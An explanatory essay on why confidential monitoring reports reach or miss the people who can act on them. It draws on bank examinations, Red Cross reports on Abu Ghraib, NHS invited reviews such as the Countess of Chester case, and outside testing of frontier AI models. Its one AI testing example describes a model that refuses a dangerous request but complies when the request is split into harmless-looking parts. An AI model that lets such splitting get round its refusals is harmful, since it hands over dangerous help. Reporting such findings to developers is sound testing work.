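# How confidential monitoring reports reach, or fail to reach, decision-makers

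## What is a confidential monitoring report, and what has to happen for it to matter?

A confidential monitoring report is a written account of an organisation's behaviour that an outside inspector, auditor or evaluator gives privately to that organisation. Prison visitors, bank examiners, hospital reviewers, nuclear inspectors and company auditors all write such reports, and outside evaluators now write them for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). For a report to matter, someone with the power to fix the problems it describes has to learn of them and act. Because the public does not see the report, few outsiders can tell whether that happened.

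### Terms, and three examples

A monitoring body is an organisation that examines another's conduct, repeatedly or on request, and reports what it finds. The report is confidential if the monitoring body gives the text only to the examined organisation, or to that organisation and a regulator, and does not publish it in full. A finding is a specific problem described in the report that someone could correct. For example, "the east wing has had no running water since May" is a finding, while "conditions are harsh" is only an impression. The addressee is the person or office that formally receives the report, and the decision-maker is the person or body with the authority and resources to correct the problem. The two are often different, in which case the finding has to reach the decision-maker through a reporting channel, the series of people and offices that pass the report on.

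On a prison visit by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva, delegates meet the authorities in charge, tour every area that detainees use, and speak privately with detainees they choose themselves. At a final meeting they present their observations and recommendations to the authorities and note the replies; a written report may follow. If the delegates find dry taps, the ICRC is the monitoring body, the dry taps are the finding, and the prison's management is the addressee. Management may also be the decision-maker if a plumber can solve the problem. It usually isn't the decision-maker for overcrowding, where a ministry or a court has to act because the solutions, as the ICRC observes, "lie largely outside the influence of the prison system".

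Bank examination reports go to people who are much better placed to act on them. Under the Federal Reserve's June 2013 guidance, *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings*, examiners generally send their reports to the bank's board of directors, which typically orders management to correct the problem. A finding might be that the bank has no workable plan for a sudden loss of deposits. Examiners call it a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. These notices are not public, according to Bank Director's *What Boards Should Know About the Regulatory Reset*, and examiners use them to push boards and managers to act.

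The third case is an outside research group that tests an unreleased model for a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The group might find that the model refuses a dangerous request but complies when a user splits the request into harmless-looking parts. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and its sample contract terms treat the assessor's own work product as OpenAI's confidential information. The addressee is the company, and the decision-maker is whoever can change the model or hold back its release. OpenAI's post does not name an office that must receive or answer a finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an arrangement closer to the banking pattern, in which the full report would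 go to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version.

### Why monitoring bodies agree to confidentiality

Confidentiality helps monitors gain access and candid information. A memorandum on the Red Cross's legal position, *The ICRC's privilege of non-disclosure of confidential information* (2016), explains that if the parties to a conflict expected the organisation's information to be used in a court case or public inquiry, they would cooperate less or refuse it entry altogether. Private dialogue also lets delegates raise a violation with those responsible while it is still going on. Confidentiality also protects detainees, who need to know that what they tell the ICRC will not expose them or their relatives to reprisals, and delegates, who work unarmed in conflict zones and depend on the trust of the armed parties around them.

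In AI, confidentiality mainly protects secrets, because evaluators handle trade secrets and unreleased products, and some results are dangerous in themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, therefore sorts the results of biological safety evaluations in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) into those that can be public, those for trusted expert networks and those that should stay private. Monitoring bodies may also restrict information among their own staff. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes such a system in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use an animal codename for it even among themselves. One side effect is that very few people can notice when a finding has gone unanswered.

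All these reasons come from parties to the agreement, and the ICRC memorandum advocates for legal protection. The reasons explain why monitoring bodies accept the terms, but they don't show whether the terms serve the people at risk.

### Five steps from delivery to correction

For a finding to matter, the monitoring body has to deliver it to someone with authority, who has to read it, understand that it is serious, and act on it. Somebody then has to check that the action worked.

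Delivery fails when a report stops at an office that cannot fix the problem, even if it reached the right organisation and everyone involved can truthfully say they passed it on. The ICRC (2004) described its method as private approaches to detaining authorities "and their superiors", but its reports on Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq did not reach senior commanders.

A delivered report can also go unread, or its recipient may read only the covering letter. Too many reports can have the same effect. According to *Reconsidering regulatory warnings*, a trade-press article in Banking Exchange about a 2017 Federal Reserve proposal, a large bank could have 100 or more uncorrected matters at a time, and its board had to review and sign off management's compliance on each one. The Federal Reserve conceded that this was "almost surely distracting" from the board's other work. The figure describes a heavily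 burdened bank, not an average one, but it shows how requiring that a board be told everything can leave it poorly informed.

Then the reader has to understand what the finding means. A reader who doesn't, partly because of how it is worded, may send a polite reply that treats a grave problem as routine. In April 2026, two heads of supervision at the Federal Reserve barred examiners from writing these notices in vague or overbroad language (Guynn and Williams, 2026, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*). A typical bank employee should be able to tell from the text what the deficiency is and what its absence would look like. This is a good test for a finding in any field.

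A finding's label matters as well as its wording. Under a rule that takes effect on 2 November 2026, two other US bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), narrow the grounds for a matter requiring attention. Examiners will need to find material harm or a risk of material harm to the bank's financial condition, or a violation of banking law, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026). They may still raise weaker procedures as "observations". Opponents objected that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, but the agencies answered that this did not match their supervisory experience. A rarer label is more informative to a board when it appears, but a weakness that later proves grave may reach the board under a heading it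 is free to ignore.

Failure to act can mean leaving a plan without a budget, letting a deadline slide, or repairing only the symptom. To prevent this, the Federal Reserve's 2013 guidance requires a timeframe in each notice, a written reply from the board, and interim progress reports for plans that run beyond one examination cycle. If the bank responds too slowly, examiners can raise the matter to the "immediate" category or consult enforcement staff. This is escalation, which means taking a finding to a higher or outside authority, or giving it a higher rank there, because the first recipient has not dealt with it. These timetables suit banks, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. A slow response may therefore arrive after the version it was meant to correct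 has been replaced.

The last step is to check the correction. Without a check, the organisation may declare the problem solved when it isn't, or the repair may lapse after a month. A finding stays open until someone has corrected it and confirmed the correction. Under the 2013 guidance, examiners keep the most urgent bank findings open until they confirm the fix, but for other findings they may rely on the bank's internal auditors after reviewing the auditors' papers. Guynn and Williams made this reliance the normal practice. Examiners now assess the internal audit's validation and do not repeat it, unless the audit function is ineffective, absent or has not validated the fix. They also may not keep a finding open to see whether the repair lasts; if it does not, they issue a new one. The change avoids duplicate work but leaves much of the checking to employees of the examined organisation.

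Outside testers of AI models sometimes do the checking themselves. A secondhand summary of an OpenAI announcement, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), describes a cycle in which the UK's AI Security Institute probed the company's safeguards against biological misuse, the company strengthened them, and the institute probed them again. Meetings took place roughly every week.

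### What the odds look like

Suppose, purely as an invented example, that each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time and that success at one step has no bearing on success at another. The chance that a finding passes all five is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

About two in three findings fail to get through, even though each of the five steps works 80% of the time. If the organisation made one step perfect, the share that get through would rise only to 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

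It is doubtful that the steps succeed or fail independently. An organisation that is short of staff, or whose managers resent inspection, is likely to read reports badly, act slowly and check little, so its failures tend to occur together. We can see the effect by keeping the average at 80% for every step but letting organisations differ.

| Assumption | Findings that pass all five steps | The same, with one step made perfect |
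|---|---|---|
| Every organisation succeeds 80% of the time at each step | 33% | 41% |
| Half succeed 95% of the time at each step, half 65% | 44% | 50% |
| Four in five always succeed, one in five always fails | 80% | 80% |

The overall figure improves as failures cluster, but careless organisations still fail to see most findings through. In the middle row, careful organisations see 77% of findings through and careless ones 12%. Perfect delivery would raise the careless organisations' figure to only 18%, because four weak steps still follow. In the bottom row, perfect delivery would achieve nothing for the fifth of organisations that need it. A monitoring body that faces such an organisation has to work on several steps at once or bypass the organisation.

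Clustering also affects how to read real statistics. If researchers measured the 80% at each step only among findings that had survived the earlier steps, 33% would be the correct overall rate, however much the failures clustered. It would be too low if they averaged across all organisations, as in the table.

Supervisors already act as if failures cluster. The Federal Reserve's guidance treats a large number of notices at one bank as a possible reason for investigation or enforcement, and it lists repeat criticisms that a bank has neglected among the matters requiring immediate attention. This guidance reflects professional judgement about troubled banks, not a measurement of how strongly failures cluster.

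### Three complaints that need different remedies

When a disaster follows a warning, people tend to say that "nobody listened". The phrase covers three different events, which leave different traces.

| What happened | What the records would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The report never arrived | No sign of it in the decision-maker's office | A named addressee with authority, a copy to a superior or regulator, a signed receipt |
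| It arrived and nobody read it properly | A receipt, but no reply that deals with the findings | Fewer findings, in order of importance and in plain words; a required answer to each |
| Someone read it and set it aside | Minutes or a reply that discuss the finding, and no correction | A deadline, written reasons for refusal, escalation to someone who can compel action |

Misjudging why a report failed wastes effort and can do harm. Clearer writing will not sway a board that understood the problem and decided not to pay to fix it. Sending the report to ten more offices helps if it got lost, but if the recipients already have too much to read, it adds to their load. The Federal Reserve's 2017 proposal shows how solving one problem can create another. Examiners would have sent most findings to senior management, and to the board only when the bank's governance was at fault or management had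 failed to correct the problem. Directors would have had less to read, but they would have depended more on management, whose performance the findings concerned, to learn of trouble early.

Officials can be right to set a finding aside, since monitoring bodies make mistakes and some repairs cost more than they are worth. When outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's risk tests for gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download, OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Giving reasons lets outsiders challenge the decision. If officials don't respond to a finding, outsiders can't tell whether they rejected it or neglected it, and an official who set it aside has an obvious motive to say later that it never came.

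When a report is confidential, the examined organisation and the monitoring body hold the records that would show which of the three events occurred, and the monitoring body may have agreed in writing not to speak publicly. Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI developer with access to its systems, documents or staff, may be better placed to see what happened. For everyone else, the easiest evidence to obtain is a dated receipt and a written answer to each finding, and both have to exist before anything goes wrong.

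## How did Red Cross reports on Abu Ghraib miss senior commanders?

Abu Ghraib is a prison near Baghdad where American soldiers abused Iraqi detainees in the autumn of 2003. The public found out from photographs the following spring. By then the ICRC had spent a year telling the occupying coalition, led by the United States and Britain, about ill-treatment in its prisons. Two senior American generals told the Senate that some of these reports had reached them late or not at all. Their account fits some of the reports but fits the one about Abu Ghraib poorly, because lawyers on the commanding general's own staff appear to have written the reply.

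### Early reports, and what changed after them

Between March and November 2003 the ICRC (2004) made some 29 visits to 14 detention sites in central and southern Iraq. It later listed what it had told the coalition about ill-treatment and what changed afterwards. On 1 April delegates spoke to the political adviser of the British commander at coalition headquarters in Doha, Qatar, about the treatment of prisoners under interrogation at Umm Qasr, a camp in southern Iraq. Interrogators there immediately stopped the systematic use of hoods and plastic handcuffs. In May the ICRC gave a memorandum based on more than 200 allegations to US Central Command, which was responsible for American forces in the region. After that it recorded one small improvement, that foreign detainees no longer had to wear wristbands marked "terrorist".

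In early July the ICRC sent a working paper with about 50 allegations against military intelligence staff at Camp Cropper, a detention site at Baghdad airport. One man said interrogators had beaten him and kept him awake for four days; an ICRC medical examination found a broken rib and blood in his urine. Soon after, the military closed the military intelligence section and moved the detainees to an ordinary facility run by military police. The ICRC then saw ill-treatment of these detainees by military intelligence decline sharply and even stop.

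General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 19 May 2004 that his headquarters had never received a Red Cross report from early July 2003, according to *All Red Cross Reports Now to Go Through Miller* (Rhem, 2004), an article by the military's press service. The dates suggest that he meant the Camp Cropper paper. If so, a report that never reached his headquarters was followed by one of the clearest improvements of the year, the closure of a section of the camp. Officers closer to the site had enough authority to close it, whatever their reasons. The ICRC's list gives only the order of events, so it can't show that the paper caused the closure.

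But closing one section and leaving the matter to local officers did not change how interrogators worked elsewhere. Three months later, delegates found military intelligence using several of the same methods at Abu Ghraib, including dark cells, tight handcuffs and loss of sleep. Similar complaints had now come from three places, but only someone who compared the reports could see this, and an officer responsible for a single site had no reason to compare them.

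The ICRC could reach senior leaders when it tried. In August 2003 it raised a different problem at what it called the highest level of the coalition: families were not being told about arrests. Notification improved somewhat, but hundreds of families still waited weeks or months for news.

### The October visit and the November paper

In mid-October 2003, ICRC delegates visited Unit 1A, the isolation section of Abu Ghraib. They saw detainees naked in empty concrete cells, in total darkness, so they broke off the visit and asked for an explanation. The military intelligence officer in charge of the interrogation told them this was "part of the process", in which detainees earned clothing, bedding and light by cooperating. The ICRC's medical delegate examined people with memory problems, incoherent speech and suicidal tendencies, and the ICRC concluded that the interrogations appeared to have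 caused these symptoms.

At Abu Ghraib, ICRC delegates saw the treatment of detainees themselves, and the officer responsible confirmed it. Much of the ICRC's other reporting from Iraq relied on private interviews with detainees, which a sceptical commander could have dismissed as the word of prisoners.

On 6 November the ICRC gave the Army a confidential working paper on the visit. According to a timeline in the Los Angeles Times (2004), the paper included the authorities' promise to follow up and improve conditions. Much of the worst abuse at the prison took place on 7 and 8 November. Even a good reporting channel could not have got the paper to a general and an order back down within a day. The better chance to prevent that abuse had come three weeks earlier, when delegates confronted the interrogation officer, but he treated the practice as routine.

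Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, who commanded coalition forces in Iraq, told the same Senate hearing that the November paper had gone to a subordinate, Brigadier General Janis Karpinski. He said he learned this only after the ICRC issued a further report in February 2004. Karpinski commanded the 800th Military Police Brigade, whose soldiers guarded the prisoners, so she was a natural recipient for complaints about guards. It is less clear that she could have changed the interrogation methods, which a military intelligence officer had explained and defended to the delegates. In terms of the five steps, she was at best the decision-maker for half of the paper's contents.

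Karpinski gave a different account of what happened to the complaint. *Officer Says Army Tried to Curb Red Cross Visits to Prison* reported in May 2004 that she said she had not seen it until late November. She signed the Army's reply on 24 December, but said lawyers who reported to Sanchez had drafted most of it. She also said senior officers in Baghdad had treated the complaint in "a light-hearted manner". The Army had reprimanded her over the abuse, so she had an obvious interest in shifting responsibility to her superiors.

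However, Colonel Mark Warren, a lawyer on Sanchez's staff, gave some support to her account of the drafting. He told senators that he had not written the letter himself but believed that others in his office had. The source is *Karpinski Was ‘Set Up,’ but Sanchez Takes the Fall*, an opinion article whose title shows its sympathies, but Warren gave this testimony in public.

If Warren was right, Sanchez's headquarters had the paper, or at least knew what was in it, weeks before Sanchez says he learned where it had gone. The two accounts can both be true, because staff lawyers answer a lot of correspondence that their commander never sees. In that case, the information reached Sanchez's own lawyers but not Sanchez.

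The Army took nearly seven weeks to reply. It assured the ICRC that "improvements are continually being made", the Los Angeles Times reported. According to the opinion article, the three-page letter also claimed that American forces at Abu Ghraib did not have to fully apply the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect prisoners and civilians in war. This response indicates that the addressee had read at least part of the complaint.

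### Where the February report went

In February 2004 the ICRC summarized its concerns in the report that later leaked. *Iraq* (2004), a statement the ICRC issued after the leak, says that Sanchez and Paul Bremer, the head of the civilian occupation authority, received the report in Baghdad. Replies to Congressman Ike Skelton show part of the report's path through Washington. Assistant Secretary of State Paul Kelly (2004) wrote for the State Department, and Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, wrote for the White House.

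| When in 2004 | Who | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| February | Bremer and Sanchez | The report, from the ICRC |
| Mid-February | National Security Council staff at the White House | Word that the report existed |
| 5 March | The State Department and National Security Council staff | A copy, by way of the US mission in Geneva |
| 11 March | Colin Powell, the Secretary of State | An internal memo describing the allegations |
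| May | Abizaid | The report |
| 7 May | Readers of the Wall Street Journal | Long excerpts |

Diplomats got the report from Geneva to Washington within about a month, but the military took up to three months to pass it one level up the chain of command, from Sanchez to Abizaid. The State Department's copy did little to inform the rest of the government. In the week after the leak, spokesmen at the Pentagon and Central Command told reporters that they had not seen the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most 'Arrested by Mistake'*.

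The delay probably did little to prolong the abuse in the photographs, since the Army had begun to investigate in January. When Rice's staff asked the Pentagon about the report in February, officials replied that they were generally aware of the allegations and that military authorities were looking into them. But the report also concluded that the ill-treatment went beyond exceptional cases and "might be considered as a practice tolerated" by the coalition. Some military intelligence officers had told ICRC delegates that detainees suffered during arrest and first questioning because there were too few military police to supervise the combat units and because intelligence officers lacked experience. Abizaid was much better placed than a prison commander to address a shortage of military police across the country, but the report did not reach him until the month newspapers published it.

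The ICRC's own caution may also have slowed the report. State Department officials told Rice's staff that the ICRC was reluctant to share it with Washington because its delegates did not want to risk their good working relationship with the American authorities in Baghdad. The officials added that the delegates were pleased with the first response and expected to report substantial improvements. This account comes from a letter in which Rice was defending the White House, and several people had relayed the information before it reached her. But it agrees with Abizaid's statement at the hearing that commanders "at the lowest level" sometimes received a report and worked on it confidentially.

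Britain had a similar dispute. In the House of Lords, Lord Marlesford asked whether four of the country's most senior officials had known of an initial decision not to show the February report to ministers, and when ministers had finally seen it (Hansard, 2004). In asking, he assumed that there had been such a decision.

### How much did Washington know?

The ICRC said it had repeatedly presented its findings to prison commanders, American military officials in Iraq and members of the Bush administration in Washington, the Los Angeles Times reported. Rice wrote that nobody had given her or the president a copy of the February report before Skelton's letter of 10 May, and that such reports were "not routinely shared with the White House". She added that Jakob Kellenberger, the ICRC's president, had not mentioned the mistreatment of detainees in Iraq when they met on 15 January.

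Powell, however, said that both President Bush and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had been fully informed of the ICRC's concerns, according to Democracy Now!'s *Powell* (2004), a short news item. In a question to the State Department, Senator Russell Feingold said that the ICRC had directly alerted senior officials there and at the Pentagon in mid-January. An email by a department official, Stephanie Williams (2004), records the question, but the claim is Feingold's premise, and he seems to have relied partly on press reports.

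Much of the conflict disappears when the claims are stated exactly. Rice denied that she and the president had received a copy, while Powell spoke of concerns, which an official can pass on in a meeting without a document. A president told only that "the Red Cross is unhappy about the prisons" has in one sense been informed, but has no finding to act on. Rice wrote that Rumsfeld had told the president about an investigation into mistreatment. It is still unclear how much detail either man had. The ICRC's claim is much better supported for Baghdad, where it could name the recipients of the February report, than for Washington.

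Officials disagreed about where such reports normally went. Rice wrote that they generally went to the Departments of State and Defense, but that she understood the ICRC often gave copies only to local commanders. Two months later a senior Pentagon official told reporters that the reports had normally stayed in the field. Abizaid testified that nobody had appointed a central point of contact. Probably there was no settled rule, and whoever first received a report decided how far to send it.

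### Lost, or read and set aside?

"We have a real problem with ICRC reports," Abizaid told the senators, and he blamed the way they moved up and down the chain of command. His argument is strong for the July 2003 paper and the February 2004 report. The November paper is harder to describe as lost, because a brigadier general signed the reply and lawyers at headquarters seem to have written it.

These officers seem to have accepted much of what the ICRC described and regarded it as permissible, although Karpinski's remark about light-heartedness suggests disbelief. People who think an allegation is false usually say that it didn't happen, but the interrogation officer explained why he kept people naked in the dark. If the December letter did dispute how far the Geneva Conventions applied, that was also a disagreement about the rules. If the officers did think the treatment was permissible,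 a clearer or better-proven report would not have changed their minds.

The Army opened a formal investigation only after 13 January 2004, when Specialist Joseph Darby, a low-ranking soldier, gave military investigators a disc of photographs. The photographs may have been more persuasive than the ICRC's written report, but Darby also gave them to people whose job was to investigate crimes, while the report went to the people who ran the prison and to lawyers who had to draft a reply. Because both the evidence and the recipients differed, it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

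In August 2004, the Independent Panel to Review DoD Detention Operations, which Rumsfeld appointed and James Schlesinger chaired, found "institutional and personal responsibility at higher levels". This finding concerned the abuse as a whole and doesn't establish who had read which Red Cross report.

### One contact, and then a Pentagon office

Major General Geoffrey Miller, the deputy commander for detainee operations in Iraq, announced the first fix at the hearing. He told the senators that every ICRC report on American detention in Iraq would now come to him, and that he would bring it to the attention of senior commanders. This directly addressed Abizaid's complaint. Reports would no longer stop with whichever brigade commander received them, and if one went missing, there would be a named officer to ask. Miller could also read reports from different prisons together.

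But Miller ran the detention operation that the ICRC was monitoring. Any serious finding would criticize his own command, and he would decide when and how to tell his superiors. He could delay or soften a bad report without being dishonest, by waiting until he had a remedy to announce with it. The generals above him would have had trouble noticing, because the arrangement gave them no other regular source. The old system had at least sent the reports to several officers, any of whom might have passed one on.

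Miller gave an example of the difficulty on the day he described his new role. The ICRC had visited Camp Bucca, a large camp in southern Iraq, that day. According to Rhem, Miller told the committee that the delegates had found the Army making an "enormous effort to improve conditions every day". He may have been right, but the senators were hearing the inspectors' findings from the man whose camps they had inspected, and had no report to compare with his account. Sending a second copy of ICRC reports to an officer outside the detention operation would have kept the advantages of a single contact and given Miller's superiors a way to check what he told them.

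In June 2004, Pentagon officials were revising a draft memorandum from Rumsfeld on the handling of ICRC reports. In an email about the draft, an Army officer listed those who would receive each report within 24 hours: the under secretary for policy, the director of the Joint Staff, the assistant secretary for public affairs, the general counsel and the department's executive secretary (U.S. Army, 2004). The Army wanted to add its Provost Marshal General, who had responsibilities for prisoners of war. With several recipients in Washington, no single commander in Iraq could hold back a report unnoticed. However, the deadline applied only to forwarding, so an office could meet it without anyone reading the whole report.

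In July the department announced an Office of Detainee Affairs, which came closer to also making someone responsible for reading the reports. Ryan Henry, the official who had said that the reports used to stay in the field, described the new route in DVIDS's *DoD Creates Office of Detainee Affairs*, a story from the military's press service. Reports would go to a deputy assistant secretary, who would convene a committee to review them and then advise Rumsfeld. The committee would include the under secretary for intelligence and representatives of the Joint Staff, the general counsel and the Army. Unlike Miller, it sat above the detention operation in Iraq. But some of its members still represented the services whose interrogators and guards the ICRC had criticised, and all of them worked for the department under examination.

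That same month the Bush administration received a critical ICRC report on Guantánamo Bay, the American detention camp in Cuba. The New York Times reported its contents on 30 November. Two days later Rumsfeld said in a television interview that he had "not had a chance to read" it. The new route may not have been working when the report arrived, and it promised him a committee's advice, which he could have received without reading the report. But *Wall Street Journal distorted ICRC report; Rumsfeld followed suit* (2004), by Media Matters, a group that monitors the American press, compared his remarks with a Wall Street Journal editorial published earlier that day. He had repeated the editorial's distortions of the report, and the group concluded that he had apparently relied on the newspaper.

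## What happens when the organisation under review commissions and holds the report?

American commanders in Iraq could decide how far an ICRC report went, but they did not choose its authors or its questions. Managers of British hospitals often have some control over all three. When they are worried about a department, they can ask a medical royal college, one of the professional bodies that set standards of care, to send a small team for an "invited review". The managers agree with the college what the team will look at, receive its report and decide who else reads it.

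The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH) described this arrangement in the guidance it was using in 2016. Requests for a review usually came from a hospital's chief executive or its medical director, the senior doctor among its managers. RCPCH staff worked out with this person, called "the client" in the guidance, what kind of help to give. The hospital agreed the names of the reviewers, and RCPCH had a process for challenging a report's content and conclusions.

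It is reasonable to let a hospital that has volunteered for scrutiny comment on the proposed reviewers and the draft report. It may know that a reviewer has a grudge, or that the draft has a ward's staffing wrong. But changes to a draft can go well beyond correcting errors. The Health Service Journal, a trade publication, reported that a different kind of NHS review had changed heavily between versions. Roger Kline, a former union official who was supporting the whistleblowers, called the result "dilution on an industrial scale". He said the evidence was the same and only the conclusions had changed, though he acknowledged that so many changes can also mean the commissioners thought the draft was rubbish.

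A commissioned report goes straight to managers with authority over the whole hospital, which gives it one advantage over the ICRC's November paper on Abu Ghraib. But when a finding concerns those managers, or calls for more than they want to do, the decision belongs to the hospital's board or an outside regulator, and both may depend on the managers to tell them about it.

### How many reports get past the managers

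In 2015 Bill Kirkup led an investigation into the deaths of 11 babies and a mother at Morecambe Bay, in north-west England. An earlier review had identified concerns there, but the public had not seen it. Since then NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, have been supposed to publish summaries of external reviews and share them with the regulator, according to the BBC's *Unpublished hospital patient safety reports exposed*.

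BBC journalists asked every trust in the UK for the royal college reviews of its services over the previous five years. They learned of 111 and obtained 80. Trusts had published 16 of the 80 and shared 26 in full with regulators. In another 22 cases the regulator had seen only part of the report, or knew only that a review had happened. Sixty-five of the 80 contained actual or potential safety concerns. Because only 26 reports were shared in full, regulators had not received the full text of at least 39 of those 65.

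The colleges told the BBC that they had carried out about 260 reviews in the period, more than twice as many as the journalists could trace. Some of the gap may be due to differences of definition, for instance if trusts left out reviews of individual doctors. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates hospitals in England, had no legal power to make a trust hand over a report, and it could not easily ask for one it didn't know existed. Kirkup had recommended that trusts register these reviews with the CQC and share them openly, according to The Independent's *Previously secret report into scandal hospital reveals safety concerns dating back years*. With a register, the CQC would at least have known which reports to request.

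HSJ has made two counts of its own. For 2016 to 2019 it found at least 70 reviews at 47 trusts, and more than 60 of them had never been published, according to Patient Safety Learning's *The serious care failings the NHS tried to keep secret*. For the period since April 2020 it traced at least 49, of which trusts had published only six "in a meaningful way", according to Patient Safety Learning's (2025) summary of the investigation. The counts use different definitions and rely on what trusts chose to disclose, so they can't show a trend. But in all three counts, trusts had published no more than about a fifth of the reports.

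### The Countess of Chester review

An organisation that commissions a review can do as much damage by influencing what the review examines as by controlling the report. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, in north-west England, more babies than expected died in the neonatal unit in 2015 and 2016. By late June 2016, consultant paediatricians had told managers that they suspected a nurse, Lucy Letby, of harming babies. Courts later convicted her of several murders and attempted murders.

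According to RCPCH's *Written Closing Submissions* (2025) to the public inquiry into these events, managers repeatedly discussed calling the police. One meeting, between the medical director, Ian Harvey, and the head of legal services, led to a recommendation to involve them. Harvey suggested inviting the college. Sue Eardley, who ran the college's review service, testified that Harvey made it clear he wanted the review before any contact with the police, and that a senior colleague had advised him to do it in that order. According to an opening statement at the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024), the hospital entered the deaths in a risk register in July as "potential damage to reputation of the neonatal service and wider Trust".

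The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH) would not review a service while the police were involved, so a hospital that called the police first could not have had a review. This rule kept reviewers out of criminal investigations, but it did not stop a hospital from calling reviewers when it should have called the police. The RCPCH now says it would probably have refused the review if its whole team had known the facts, because the police might become involved later.

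Under the terms of reference, the reviewers were to look for "any identifiable common factors or failings" that might explain the rise in deaths. This was beyond an invited review, in which a team of clinicians and a lay member spends a day or two interviewing people and compares the service with professional standards. The team may notice thin staffing or poor teamwork, but finding out why a particular baby died requires going through that baby's notes and post-mortem results. Eardley accepted that the team could not have met this term, and said that nobody had asked her before or since to find out why death rates had risen. Harvey had expected the college to examine case notes, although he accepted that the terms did not provide for it.

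Eardley had understood the purpose differently. She thought Harvey wanted to assure himself and the board that nothing else explained the deaths before he dealt with the doctors' concerns about the nurse. Doctors often diagnose this way, ruling out the ordinary causes first. But the team could not examine the deaths, so it could rule out little, and nobody was investigating the suspicion while it tried.

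The college made the mistake easier to make. Eardley accepted that she had rushed the proposal, and she did not get adequate advice from a clinician, which the college's guidance required. An external review later found that the college seldom turned down a request. The hospital's briefing pack contained the doctors' analysis of Letby's shifts, but only the lead reviewer took it as a warning about a member of staff. These admissions are more persuasive than the college's claim that Harvey gave Eardley a vaguer account than managers had heard in their own meetings. That claim shifts blame to the hospital, and a note by Harvey records that he told her about a nurse's suspension. Eardley does not remember this, but a colleague recalls her mentioning the suspension shortly before the visit.

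The reviewers as a group learned exactly what the paediatricians suspected only when they arrived on the morning of 1 September 2016. Eardley recalled that Harvey and the director of nursing played down the suspicions. The college believes its team should have stopped at that point, but the team continued its interviews. One reviewer warned Harvey that they might not be able to explore the deaths in detail. Harvey accepted in evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024) that the review had not excluded the possibility that Letby had harmed babies.

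### From the medical director to the board

The college sent its final report to Harvey on 28 November, according to a log that the Thirlwall Inquiry obtained. The log also contains a comment from someone who thought the report was good but wondered "why they didn't involve the police if they had those suspicions".

On 6 January 2017 Harvey wrote to the college about sharing the report. He said he was worried that there were effectively two reports, one confidential and the other for dissemination. With Morecambe Bay in mind, he wrote, "We don't want to be seen as concealing anything."

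The directors received the report at a board meeting on 10 January, six weeks after Harvey did. Judith Moritz, a BBC correspondent, reported from the inquiry that the report had six points under the heading "immediate recommendations". But according to the minutes, the chief executive, Tony Chambers, told the board that it made "a number of recommendations although nothing immediate". Chambers denied that this was false. He told the inquiry that an immediate recommendation is one that a hospital acts on that day because patients are at immediate risk, and that he had seen nothing of that kind in the review.

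This line in the minutes does not show which of Harvey's two versions the directors had. If they had the confidential one, they could have checked the chief executive's summary against it, though perhaps not in the meeting where they first saw it. If they had the version for dissemination, they could not have judged what was missing. They also had little else to compare it with, because the board did not routinely receive information about neonatal deaths in 2015/16. The inquiry called this a failing of governance, according to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, a legal summary. The hospital did not ask the police to investigate until May 2017.

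Lady Justice Thirlwall, who chaired the Thirlwall Inquiry, presented her findings to Parliament on 15 September 2026 in *The Report*. She found that none of the reviews hospital leaders commissioned after the doctors raised their concerns had addressed whether anyone was deliberately harming babies, according to LBC's *Three babies murdered by Lucy Letby could have been saved*. Those reviews could therefore neither confirm nor dispel the suspicion of deliberate harm. She also found that the leaders had put the hospital's reputation ahead of the babies' safety. She did not examine Letby's convictions, and her criticism of the leaders does not depend on them.

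The inquiry concluded that earlier action could have prevented three deaths. The college's review did not cause them, because Letby had moved to administrative duties in July, before the reviewers came. But the review did cause delay, because the hospital could appear to be investigating for the rest of the year without anyone testing the allegation.

It is harder to say how far this was deliberate. *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (Ham, 2026) reports that the inquiry criticised Harvey for seeking to control the narrative. But Harvey says he expected the reviewers to go through the case notes, which is not obviously what someone who wanted an empty review would expect. He may have wanted a real answer, but in a form the hospital could manage. The invited review let him pursue both aims, and nobody outside the hospital's management had to approve the choice.

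### When reviewers do find the problem

In 2015 the Royal College of Physicians reviewed a unit at the Royal Liverpool Hospital that treated vasculitis, a disease of the blood vessels. The reviewers recommended that the hospital check "without delay" that every patient from the previous two years was on the correct treatment. Eighteen months later, the hospital had checked fewer than a quarter of the roughly 400 people under the unit's care.

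The BBC reported that the checks on one group of 26 patients on powerful drugs found that two had received them inappropriately, four had received possibly excessive doses, and three had died while suffering side effects. These findings do not establish that the drugs caused the deaths or that a faster audit would have prevented them.

The college knew the work was late. It sent emails threatening to tell the CQC if the hospital did not finish the audit, but it never told the CQC. The hospital told the CQC only that a review had taken place. The CQC said it would have monitored the outcome if it had known an audit was necessary. The college later said it was satisfied that the trust had made reasonable attempts, though it was disappointed with the speed. It also said the trust had a clear obligation to share serious concerns with the CQC. The hospital said it had since carried out the recommendations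 or built them into longer-term work.

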